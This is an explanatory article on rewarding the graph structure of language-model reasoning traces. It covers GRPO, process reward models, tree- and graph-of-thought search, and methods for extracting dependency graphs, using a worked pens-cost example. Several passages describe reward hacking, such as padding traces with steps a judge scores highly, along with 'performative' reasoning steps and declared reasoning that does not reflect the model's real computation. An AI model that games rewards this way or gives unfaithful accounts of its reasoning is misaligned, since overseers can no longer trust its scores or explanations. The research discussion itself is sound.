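# Training on the graph structure of model reasoning rather than its text

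## What does it mean to reward the structure of reasoning instead of its text?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of these models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They restate the problem, try a method, abandon it, calculate and check. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. The steps are written in sequence, but a late calculation may depend on a fact from the beginning and on nothing in between. A graph can show these dependencies by representing each step as a point and drawing lines between the steps that depend on each other. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models using structural rewards, which score the shape of such graphs. Once the graph is built, the purest versions of these rewards ignore both the wording of the steps and whether the answer is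 correct.

Suppose a model takes seven steps to answer the school problem "Pens come in packs of 6 for 4 pounds; what do 42 pens cost?"

| Step | What the model writes | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pack holds 6 pens and costs 4 pounds; the order is for 42 pens | nothing earlier |
| 2 | Try a price per pen: 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | Drop this, because the rounding would spoil the total | 2 |
| 4 | 42/6 = 7 packs | 1 |
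| 5 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Check: 28/7 = 4, the price of a pack | 5 |
| 7 | The answer is 28 pounds | 5 |

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest reward for the pens problem is 1 for the answer 28 and 0 for anything else. This is an outcome reward, and computing it requires only an answer key.

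The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check and revise its work without being taught to. Its reasoning traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

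DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes as the predominant method for this kind of training. GRPO comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and samples instead. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

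Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in attempts with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Say the model tries the pens problem four times, gets 28 once, and three times multiplies 0.67 by 42 to get 28.14. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

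Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the seven-step trace earns a positive advantage, training reinforces the abandoned steps 2 and 3 as much as steps 4 and 5, which led to the answer. When all the attempts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much the attempts' reasoning differs. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of the method.

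*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also inflates advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight successes among 16 gets 1. With a graded score, even tiny differences can be inflated. Suppose four attempts get structural scores of 0.58, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.57. The top one has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct attempt received above. So when a structural reward is used alone under GRPO, a difference of 0.01 can produce as large an advantage as the difference between right and wrong does under an outcome reward.

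One remedy for coarse credit is to score each step separately with a second model, called a process reward model. In the version described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this model estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the question and everything up to that step. *DeepSeekMath* includes a form of GRPO that normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Steps 3 and 5 of the pens trace can then receive different credit.

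The judge is itself a learned model, and training can exploit its mistakes. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts process models with outcome rewards, which are hard to hack as long as the answer checker is trustworthy. Under the summing rule in *DeepSeekMath*, an extra step with an above-average score raises the advantage of every token before it, so training rewards padding that the judge scores highly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns of this, but its evidence is indirect. Token length varied more at the level of steps (a standard deviation of 71.7) than at the level of whole traces (50.6), which is compatible with padding but doesn't demonstrate it. DeepSeek left process reward models out of R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the course of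 that project, gives three reasons: the models can be hacked, steps in general reasoning are hard to define exactly, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct.

### The vocabulary of graphs

In graph theory, each step of the trace is a node, and each dependence is an edge from the earlier step to the later one. The pens trace has seven nodes and seven edges: 1→2, 2→3, 1→4, 1→5, 4→5, 5→6 and 5→7. The node at the start of an edge is the parent of the node at its end. A path is a series of connected edges followed in their direction, such as 1→4→5→7. No path leads back to its starting point, so this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It would also be a tree if no step had more than one parent, but step 5 has two because it multiplies the packs from step 4 by the price from step 1.

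*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) because they can include that extra edge. Trees are easy to build but cannot show two lines of thought merging. An unrestricted graph can show any connection between steps, but it may not follow the order in which the model wrote them. A DAG can show merging while keeping the steps in order.

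A connected component is a set of nodes linked by paths of edges, ignoring the edges' direction. The pens graph has one. Removing the edge 1→2 would split it into two, with the failed attempt in its own component.

A reward for the share of steps that are the answer or have a path to it would be 4/7, about 0.57, since four of the seven nodes (1, 4, 5 and 7) qualify. Most teachers would want fewer abandoned attempts and would be glad of the check, but neither the abandoned attempt nor the check counts toward this score, because neither leads to step 7. Adding an edge 6→7, on the ground that the model answers because the check succeeded, would raise the share to 5/7 without changing the text of the trace.

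### Declared, inferred and causal graphs

So a lot depends on where the edges come from. In a declared graph, the model writes them itself. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give every step an identifier, a list of parents and its content. For example, step 5 would have the identifier 5, the parents 1 and 4, and the text "7 × 4 = 28". *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write arithmetic as a graph of constants and operations, which a program executes to get the answer.

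An inferred graph comes from a separate program or model that reads ordinary reasoning text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ask a language model to pick each step's parents from among the earlier steps, while *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups similar steps and links groups that follow one another. Such a graph can hold a lot of detail without any of the original text. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each edge has a type, such as inference or repetition, and a strength. The program that predicts reasoning quality receives these and no text.

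The causal graph consists of the dependencies that hold in the model's computation, and finding it takes an experiment. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, delete one step, keep the others, and let the model write a later step again. If the new version means something different, the later step depended on the deleted one. In their example, a problem about a runner, the step "Each sprint is 60 meters" kept its meaning when they removed the sentence that had stated the 60 metres, but changed when they removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Eighty people who tried to pick the influential step out of four candidates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test cannot show whether a step depends on the one immediately before it, because the model simply writes the deleted step again. Four of the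 seven edges in the pens graph join adjacent steps, so the test cannot check them.

The three graphs can differ because a declared parent is just text, and nothing forces the computation to go through it. A model can list step 4 as a parent of step 5 and still get 28 directly from the question. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having models write a checklist, query or similar structure before a decision, and then editing the structure. Many decisions agreed with the original structure, but the share that also followed the edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower, on average, on three of four benchmarks.

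An inferred graph records which steps a reader thinks follow from which, and readers can disagree. For example, the check in step 6 divides by the 7 from step 4, so a strict annotator would add an edge 4→6. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) describes a written rationale as a projection of an underlying dependency structure, so several texts may be faithful to the same graph. An inferred graph can also differ from the causal one because the model can see the question throughout. If step 1, which only restates the facts, is deleted, step 4 may well stay the same. The edge 1→4 would then belong in the inferred graph but not in the causal one. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of graph directly. It measured how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one, and this measure recovered the edges in the inferred graphs no better than a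 rule that links each step to its nearest predecessors.

The causal graph and the others are useful for different purposes. Explaining why the model answered 28 requires the causal graph. To check whether an argument holds up, a reader needs to know what follows from what in the text, which a good inferred graph shows.

### The appeal of scoring shape

Wang and colleagues begin with tasks that have no list of correct answers, such as strategic planning and philosophical inquiry, where outcome rewards have nothing to check against. Labels for individual steps are expensive even in mathematics. A structural score needs only the trace. It can also distinguish between attempts that an outcome reward would score the same, since four correct solutions to the pens problem may have four different structures, though the better solution may not get the higher score.

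Liu and colleagues put more weight on saving computation. They argue that judging what plain text means is a bottleneck in training, whereas standard graph software can test whether a path reaches the answer. This is convincing for declared graphs, where the text includes the edges. For inferred graphs, the computation can shift to finding the edges. Lee and colleagues query a large model once per step to find its incoming edges, and one of the models they studied averages 456 steps on AIME problems. With 16 attempts per question, the number DeepSeek used, that comes to about 7,300 queries per question. Lee and colleagues built their procedure for analysis, not training, and procedures that need less computation exist, but they produce cruder graphs.

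Rewarding structure can also control how a model reasons. An outcome reward gives the same score to a direct solution and one that reaches the same answer after five dead ends, but a structural reward can favour either. DeepSeek had already tried a modest reward for form when it rewarded the share of words in the target language to stop its model mixing languages. This made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. Rewarding the graph extends the idea from the choice of language to the organisation of the reasoning.

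A high structural score is more useful if it tends to accompany other qualities we want, such as soundness, which means that the premises are true and every step follows from what it depends on. Structure alone cannot guarantee soundness. If a model writes 7 × 4 = 26 in step 5 and carries the 26 through to step 7, the graph's edges don't change, so neither does any score that depends only on them. Structure could still go together with soundness often enough to be useful, and experiments can settle whether it does.

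Another hope is that a person or a weaker model could follow the trace more easily and find its errors. This legibility needs its own tests, because a model might reason soundly in a form nobody can check, or present a wrong argument clearly.

One worry about rewarding structure is performative reasoning, which is made up of steps that look like reasoning but have no effect on the answer. Models already produce some of these steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model often settles on its answer well before the trace ends, and the remaining steps don't change that answer's probability. Rewarding well-connected graphs might teach a model to connect its reasoning, or just to write connected steps around an answer it already has.

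## What did tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought show about the value of structure?

Before anyone rewarded models for the structure of their reasoning, researchers used an ordinary program to impose structure from outside the model. The program kept a tree or graph of partial solutions, which these papers call thoughts. It prompted the model for several candidate thoughts, scored them (often by prompting the model again), and then kept some, dropped others or had the model merge them. The model got no extra training. These methods did well in their original papers, but they tested a different kind of structure from that of a single reasoning trace.

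### Searching a tree

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for possible first operations. GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The program then has GPT-4 rate each candidate three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It keeps the five best candidates and starts the next round from those, completing a solution in three rounds. The first candidate should survive, because 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, but the second cannot make 24.

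On 100 fairly hard games, this search solved 74%, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 9% for a majority vote among 100 chains. Yao and colleagues also tried a tougher baseline, which counted a game as solved if any of 100 chains was right. This baseline reached 49%. It generated about as much text as the tree search but cost $0.47 per game, compared with $0.74 for the tree.

The errors suggest that the tree helped by letting GPT-4 reject a bad first step, such as 4 + 9, before building on it. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first operation, so their remaining steps were wasted.

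Repeated guessing can come close to tree search, though, if a reliable checker picks out the correct guesses. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) used the same 100 games and made 150 direct attempts at each, without chain of thought. With a sound checker, this solved 70%. The tree search needed no such checker, which is an advantage on tasks that don't have one, but a few lines of code can check answers in the Game of 24.

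The quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose thoughts and the weaker GPT-3.5 rate them, the search solved 64% of games, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) reported 72% with GPT-4 proposals and GPT-3.5 ratings, at a cost of $33.53 for 100 games. Ratings still mattered, since accuracy in that study dropped significantly when the model rated each thought only once.

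Bad ratings can also cause the search to discard good branches. On small crosswords, tree search filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a rare word as a mistake, which led the search to abandon a correct grid. With this pruning switched off, the search reached correct solutions to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the normal search had missed. It still did worse overall because it no longer had a good way to choose which branches to explore.

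Outside puzzles like these, the gains were smaller. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, a simpler version of the method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90%. In a creative writing task, tree search raised the average coherence score from 6.93 to 7.56 out of 10, but repeatedly revising a single draft without tree search scored 7.67.

### Merging in a graph

A tree can't combine the results of two branches. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added merging, and its main example was sorting long lists of digits. The user writes a fixed plan before the run starts. The model splits the list into pieces and makes several attempts at sorting each piece. The program scores the attempts and keeps the best one for each piece. The model then merges the sorted pieces in pairs, again with several attempts, until one list remains.

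Simple code computes the scores here by counting neighbouring digits in the wrong order and digits that appear too often or too rarely. If a piece contains 3, 1, 4 and 1 and the model returns 1, 3, 4, the missing 1 counts as an error.

With GPT-3.5 and lists of 128 digits, graph of thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than tree of thoughts and cost more than 31% less. On 64 digits, its error was about 65% lower than that of a chain of thought, but it cost much more. On 32 digits, it barely improved on the cheaper of two tree-of-thoughts settings.

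Besta and colleagues credit these gains to splitting the task into easy parts and merging the results. This seems right, but a person supplied the plan, which is merge sort, a textbook algorithm. The experiment shows that a weak model sorts better when it follows a good algorithm, but not that a model would find a good decomposition by itself or that graphs help on problems where nobody knows the right plan.

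"Graph of Thoughts" also makes a more general argument for merging. It defines the volume of a thought as the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to it. In a chain of N thoughts, the last one can draw on all the others, but only after about N steps. In a tree where every thought has k successors, a final thought is only about log_k N steps from the start, but it can draw only on the thoughts along its own branch. If the branches merge again, the last thought can draw on nearly all N and still be about log_k N steps away. However, volume counts every thought that could have contributed, so it would be the same even if the model ignored one of the thoughts it merged.

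### What later comparisons found

In *On the Diagram of Thought*, Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2024) moved the graph into the model's own output. One model writes proposals, criticisms and a summary in a single trace, and records which earlier nodes each new node depends on. In the terms used here, this is a declared graph. No outside program runs a search, though a validator can block malformed records. Zhang, Yuan and Yao intended models to learn the format through fine-tuning (further training on examples).

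In *GoT-R1*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on GSM8K as baselines for their own method, which trains a model to write graphs. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model that already reasons before it answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B unaided | 93.78% | about 1.8 million (estimate) |
| Tree of thoughts | 70.81% | 33.5 million |
| Graph of thoughts | 90.67% | 4.3 million |
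| Diagram of Thought | 51.02% | 1.5 million |

On the GSM8K test set, tree of thoughts scored 23 percentage points lower than the model alone and used about 18 times as many tokens. That ratio relies on an estimated total for the unaided model, calculated by multiplying its average of 1,396 tokens per question by the 1,319 questions in the test set.

The external methods scored badly, but the versions tested were not the strongest possible. The tree search always ran for eight steps, on problems that often need fewer, and kept only two candidates at each step. Graph of thoughts had no task-specific plan like merge sort. It generated three solutions, had the model judge them, and combined the best two. Diagram of Thought relied on a prompt alone, without the fine-tuning its inventors intended. Li and colleagues don't report whether Qwen3-4B's own thinking mode was on during these runs. The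 earlier gain on GSM8K with GPT-4 came from a much shallower tree, so the 70.81% probably reflects this set-up as well as the general idea.

External search probably helps less now than it did in 2023. The search program made the model consider alternatives, check them and backtrack. Models trained by reinforcement learning now do much of this in their own traces, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did without being shown how. Running such a model inside a search program can interrupt reasoning that already worked.

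*Reasoning Topology Matters* (Huang, 2026) tested a more flexible graph called Network-of-Thought. The model first drafts a graph of facts, subgoals, constraints and conclusions. A program then picks the node to work on next, favouring nodes that the model is unsure of, that other nodes depend on, or that conflict with something. The model expands that node, and the cycle repeats until the conclusions reach a set confidence or it reaches 20 steps.

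Huang ran chains, trees and networks with three models on four tasks: GSM8K, the Game of 24, HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from two documents, and ProofWriter, which tests logical deduction. Under exact answer matching, the network scored highest in six of the 12 combinations of model and task, the chain in five and the tree in one. Three of the network's six leads were two points or less. On ProofWriter, the chain scored highest with both of the larger models, in one case by 18 points over the tree, although the task should have suited a graph because its conclusions rest on many premises at once.

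The paper's headline HotpotQA result with GPT-4o-mini is 91.0% for the network and 86.3% for the chain, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the paper used a lenient language-model judge for the network and exact matching for the chain. When the same judge was used for everything, the chain got 95.7%, the network 91.0% and the tree 88.0%. The chain also used about a tenth of the network's tokens.

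Huang's test of the controlling program is more informative about structure. If the shape of the graph is a good guide to what needs work, a rule that chooses nodes by their position in it should beat random choice. On HotpotQA, the choice made almost no difference. On ProofWriter, the rule beat random choice by 1.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2.7 with Qwen2.5-72B, but did 10.6 points worse than random choice with Llama-3.3-70B.

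The network's clearest gain was on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o-mini solved 75% of games with it and 58% with a single chain. But the network used nearly 14 times as many tokens, and Huang did not compare it with 14 chains. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues for that kind of comparison because extra computation improves accuracy by itself. It recommends drawing as many independent chains as the budget allows and taking the most common answer. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, did worse than this baseline when given the same number of tokens. Neither is a tree search, so the result doesn't show whether tree search would also do worse, but it is a good reason to discount gains from any method that makes many calls and is compared only with a single chain. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci,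 Qian and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that voting across samples used computation better than letting a model think for longer, although self-reflection also used it better than longer thinking.

### Structure across attempts and structure within a trace

In tree of thoughts, the tree describes how a program organised many samples, and each path from the root to an answer is an ordinary chain. The pens graph from the previous section instead shows how the steps of one finished trace depend on each other. Either structure can be complex when the other is simple or absent.

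Reinforcement learning has used the first kind of structure with some success. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) samples a few complete answers, finds the points where the model was least certain what to write next, and branches off new answers from there. A step's value is the share of answers continuing from it that are correct. Suppose six attempts at the pens problem share step 1. Three go on to count packs, and all reach 28. The other three try a price per pen, and only one recovers and reaches 28. Step 1 then has a value of 4/6, counting packs has 1, and the price per pen has 1/3. A step's reward is its gain over the average for the whole tree plus its gain over its parent, so counting packs gets 0.67 and the price per pen gets −0.67. (The method then shrinks the rewards of steps that several attempts share.) Plain GRPO would have reinforced the price-per-pen step in the one attempt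 that recovered.

With the same budget for generating text, Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks after this training, against 41.6% after training on independent samples. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points. The tree version also got more training computation, because the same budget produced 30 overlapping answers per question instead of 16. Another tree method, Monte Carlo tree search, which is the classic one from game-playing programs, found correct answers less often than independent sampling with an equal budget.

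Other versions branch in different places. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches between an agent's complete steps, which saves tool calls as well as tokens. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) branches where the model stops thinking and starts its answer. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) surveys such methods and concludes that they mainly use trees to assign credit or save computation.

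*GraphPO* (2026) adds merging. After each step, the model summarises its progress so far, and the program groups attempts whose summaries are nearly the same. If two attempts both establish "7 packs at 4 pounds each", the program pools their evidence about how often that position leads to the right answer and does less repeat exploration from it. At equal token budgets, Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 40.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 37.7% for the best tree method and 32.3% for GRPO. The gaps were similar for two other models.

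Merging has to be selective. GraphPO lost accuracy when it merged too readily, which suppressed useful exploration, and also when it never merged, which reduced it to a tree. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and Rafique (2026) saw merging limit exploration in a tree-of-thought method that merges similar thoughts. The method reached candidate solutions quickly, then ran out of paths to explore and could not use the rest of its budget.

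GraphPO also comes closest to a structural reward, because it gives a bonus to attempts that reach a shared position in fewer steps. It multiplies this bonus by how often the position leads to a correct answer, so a short route to a position that never does gets no bonus. The rest of its reward is based on how much a step raises the share of correct final answers, and is reduced when the summaries before and after the step are similar. TreeRL's step values come only from checking final answers.

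So the evidence supports structure across attempts, at least for training and for puzzles where an early mistake rules out a solution and a partial solution is easy to judge. Very little of it bears on structure within a trace. TreeRL would reward disorganized reasoning as much as organized reasoning if both led to correct answers equally often. The only result here for a graph that a model writes within a single trace, without external search, is Diagram of Thought's 51%, which came from a small model with no training in the format.

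## How is a graph extracted from a chain of thought?

Most reasoning models don't output an explicit graph, so anyone who wants to study or reward the structure of their traces has to infer one from the text. The usual procedure is to cut the trace into steps, decide what counts as a node, draw edges and often compress the result. Research groups make different choices at each stage, so the same trace can produce quite different graphs.

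### Cutting the text into steps

The simplest rule, used in *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), starts a new step at every line break. But models also use line breaks for layout, for example within a single formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the trace at blank lines, then rejoin the pieces, starting a new step only at words that often signal one, such as "so" or "but". They chose these words by hand for each family of models because different families use different words. "Therefore" is common in traces from Qwen3 but rarer in those from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which often introduces a new subgoal with "need".

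CoT2Graph, the method from *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, also cuts at cue words, but it joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. The pens trace is about 230 characters long, so this rule would leave it with at most two nodes. Real traces are much longer, and on 545 traces from a small model answering graduate-level science questions, the rule produced an average of 62 steps per trace. About 91.5% of these steps matched the ones GPT-5 Mini found in the same text, and nearly all the rest contained more than one of GPT-5 Mini's steps. Agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers.

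The same paper also tried to cut traces by meaning, using software that represents each sentence as a list of numbers and groups neighbouring sentences that are similar. None of the variants gave stable boundaries. The groups often depended more on sentence length and stock phrases than on the reasoning. The task is difficult partly because there may be no single right way to divide a trace. For example, steps 4 and 5 of the pens trace could be two calculations or two halves of one.

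*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets clear step boundaries by asking the model to number its steps as it writes, with no more than ten per trace. But numbering the steps changes the reasoning, and the method doesn't help with traces that already exist.

### Linking steps by dependence

Once the text is split into steps, the program has to find each step's parents. Zhang and colleagues show the model DeepSeek-V3.2 one step at a time, with a list of earlier steps that could be its parents. The list contains the current main branch, which runs from the first step to the latest one, and the end points of a few other branches. At step 5 of the pens trace, the main branch is 1→4 and the abandoned attempt ends at step 3, so the model can choose steps 1, 3 and 4 but not step 2. A short list saves computation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models choose less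 accurately from a long one. But if a later step had reused the 0.67 from step 2, the model couldn't have selected the right parent.

Under the prompt, a step can continue from the latest step, backtrack to one earlier step on the main branch, or merge two or more branches. The prompt describes merging as rare and has the model prefer "continue" when in doubt. If a step combines two results from the main branch, the model must choose "continue" or "backtrack", which gives the step only one parent. Step 5 of the pens trace would therefore lose its edge from step 1. The edges mostly show which line of thought a step belongs to and can miss some of the results it uses, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as semantic dependencies.

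Ling and colleagues prompt a model to read the whole trace and list each step's direct dependencies. A step depends on another if it uses the other's conclusion as a premise. The model gives each dependency a confidence between 0 and 1 and leaves out any below 0.3. A step can depend on any number of others. For example, the model might list step 5 as depending on step 4 with a confidence of 1.0 and on step 1 with 0.9.

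To assign its edge types, CoT2Graph shows the small model Llama-3.1-8B every pair of steps, 21 pairs for the pens trace, and asks how the earlier one contributes to the later one. The possible answers are:

- inference, where the later step follows directly from the earlier one;
- background information, where the earlier step supplies facts or assumptions;
- observation, where the later step comments on the earlier one or relates to it more loosely;
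- meta-reflection, where the later step plans or checks the reasoning;
- repetition, where both steps express much the same thing;
- none.

The model also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. The edge 4→5 would probably be an inference and 5→6 a meta-reflection, since step 6 checks step 5. Unlike untyped edges, these types help separate premises from passing remarks. But an "observation" edge may mean only that two steps are loosely related, so counting all edges together would mix strong dependencies with very weak ones.

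### Linking steps by level or order

Other methods build the graph without asking a model to find each step's parents. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns long traces into trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree. DeepSeek-v3 first writes a numbered sketch of the main stages of the reasoning. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-v3 then matches each thought to one or more stages and labels its relation to the previous thought as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

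The program builds the tree from these matches using a fixed rule. If a thought belongs to a later stage than the newest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise, it starts a new branch from the most recent node in the stage before its own. A thought that covers several stages becomes a chain of nodes.

Suppose the sketch of the pens trace has three stages: read the order, find the number of packs, and find the cost. Step 5 calculates the cost, so it goes under step 4. If DeepSeek-v3 treats step 6 as a separate thought about the cost, step 6 belongs to the same stage as step 5, so the rule also places it under step 4, beside the calculation it checks. The label "verification" still records the purpose of step 6, but the tree doesn't show that it depends on step 5.

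Minegishi and colleagues define the nodes differently. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers average the hidden states over each step, then use a standard algorithm, K-means, to sort the steps from all the questions in a dataset into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node. On school math problems, one cluster contained multiplications, another additions, and a third sentences beginning with "Wait". An edge connects two clusters when a step from one immediately follows a step from the other. If the model returns to a cluster, the graph contains a cycle. SARL, the reward method of Wang and colleagues, builds its graphs in a similar way.

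The choice of layer affects the measurements. Minegishi and colleagues calculate a graph's diameter by finding the shortest route between each pair of nodes and taking the longest of these, with distances measured between cluster centres. For the same text, deeper layers gave larger diameters, which they link to richer representations and broader exploration. But hidden states often have larger values in deeper layers, which would by itself increase the distances, so diameters from different layers may not be comparable.

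| Method | A node is | An edge from A to B means |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a step or a run of steps | B continues from A or returns to it |
| Ling and colleagues | a numbered step | B uses A's conclusion |
| CoT2Graph | a step or a group of repeated steps | A contributes to B in one of four ways |
| Jiang and colleagues | the part of a thought that belongs to one stage | B belongs to a later stage and branches from A |
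| Minegishi and colleagues | a cluster of similar steps | a step in B came right after a step in A |

The order of steps in a model's reasoning is much easier to record than which earlier steps each one used. *GRADE* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are models that act through tools. An agent's log already shows the order of its actions, but not what each one relied on. Researchers can sometimes observe these dependencies, as when an agent edits a named file, and can add logging to catch more. Otherwise they have to assume them, and the weakest assumption is that every step used everything before it. A written argument contains no file accesses to observe, so its "uses" edges have to come from a reader's judgment or from the model's declaration.

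### Compressing the graph

Long traces produce large graphs, which some methods shrink. Zhang and colleagues combine each unbranched run of steps into a single "super-node". This keeps the branches and merges but hides the length of each run, so a branch of two steps looks the same as a branch of 20.

CoT2Graph merges steps that repeat each other, which affects 10.8% of its nodes. In the pens trace, step 5 ("7 × 4 = 28") and step 7 ("The answer is 28 pounds") might count as a repetition and become one node. If the model had also drawn an edge from the check (step 6) to the answer, the merged graph would contain a loop from the result to the check and back. The merging would cause this loop, since all the original edges pointed forward in the text.

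Ling and colleagues filter edges by comparing five attempts at the same question. An edge's weight in one attempt is 70% the model's confidence and 30% the overlap in wording between the two steps it connects. The program adds up the edge's weights, divides by five, and removes the edge if the result is below 0.3. An edge with a weight of 0.7 therefore has to appear in at least three attempts. This and a related filter removed between 35% and 70% of the remaining steps, depending on the model and the dataset. The aim is to write a better trace from what the attempts share, so the final graph doesn't describe any one of them. Ling and colleagues warn that the attempts may share a mistake, which this filter would keep.

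### Three graphs of the pens trace

The next table shows three of these methods applied to the pens trace by hand; a model might choose differently in places. In the column for Ling and colleagues, step 1 is treated as the source of the facts in the question. The column for Minegishi and colleagues is based on five assumed clusters: facts, division, doubt, multiplication and answer.

| Step | Parents under Zhang and colleagues | Parents under Ling and colleagues | Edge under Minegishi and colleagues |
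|---|---|---|---|
| 2. 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 | 1 | facts → division |
| 3. Drop this | 2 | 2 | division → doubt |
| 4. 42/6 = 7 packs | 1 | 1 | doubt → division |
| 5. 7 × 4 = 28 | 4 | 1 and 4 | division → multiplication |
| 6. Check: 28/7 = 4 | 5 | 4 and 5 | multiplication → division |
| 7. The answer is 28 pounds | 6 | 5 | division → answer |

Step 4 shows the difference between "uses" and "comes next". It uses the 42 and the 6 from step 1 and nothing from step 3, so in Ling and colleagues' graph its edge comes from step 1. The cluster graph links it to the doubt in step 3 only because that was the previous step. The cluster graph also has cycles because the trace returns to division twice, although the three divisions have different purposes. With more clusters, the divisions might fall into separate nodes, which would remove the cycles.

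A reward that makes sense for one kind of graph can be useless for another. Under the simple reward from earlier, the share of nodes that are the answer or lead to it, the graph based on use still scores 0.57. The graph from Zhang and colleagues' rules scores 5/7, or 0.71, because the instruction to prefer "continue" puts the check on the path to the answer. Compressing that graph leaves three super-nodes (step 1, the abandoned attempt, and steps 4 to 7), two of which count, so the score becomes 0.67. The cluster graph scores 1.00, as it would for any trace that ends with its answer, because its edges follow the order of the text and so always lead to the end.

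### How reliable are the edges?

The most demanding test compares a model's edges with edges that people have drawn. Lee and colleagues tested several models this way, and the best, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 score of 0.646. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's edges that are right, with recall, the share of the human edges that the model finds. If both were 0.646, about 35% of the model's edges would be wrong and it would miss about 35% of the human ones. Some of the errors may be correct links with the wrong label, because the task also includes labelling each edge's type.

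The result looked much better when Lee and colleagues corrected 30 model-generated graphs and scored the originals against the corrected versions, which gave an F1 of 0.869. One likely reason is that a person checking a graph accepts plausible edges they wouldn't have drawn themselves and overlooks some missing ones. The 30 traces may also have been easier.

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found a similar gap in medical diagnosis. It used GPT-5.4 to turn 750 reasoning traces into graphs. The author checked a sample, judged 1,754 of its 1,783 edges correct, and found 94.8% of the important relationships present. But when Claude Opus 4.7 made new graphs for 20 of the traces, their average similarity to the originals was only 0.593. Graphs of different traces within the same cluster had an average similarity of 0.456, so two graphs of the same text were only moderately more alike. Both can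 be reasonable readings of the text, so the difference is less of a problem for a doctor reading one graph than for training, where small differences in score can decide which attempts the model learns from.

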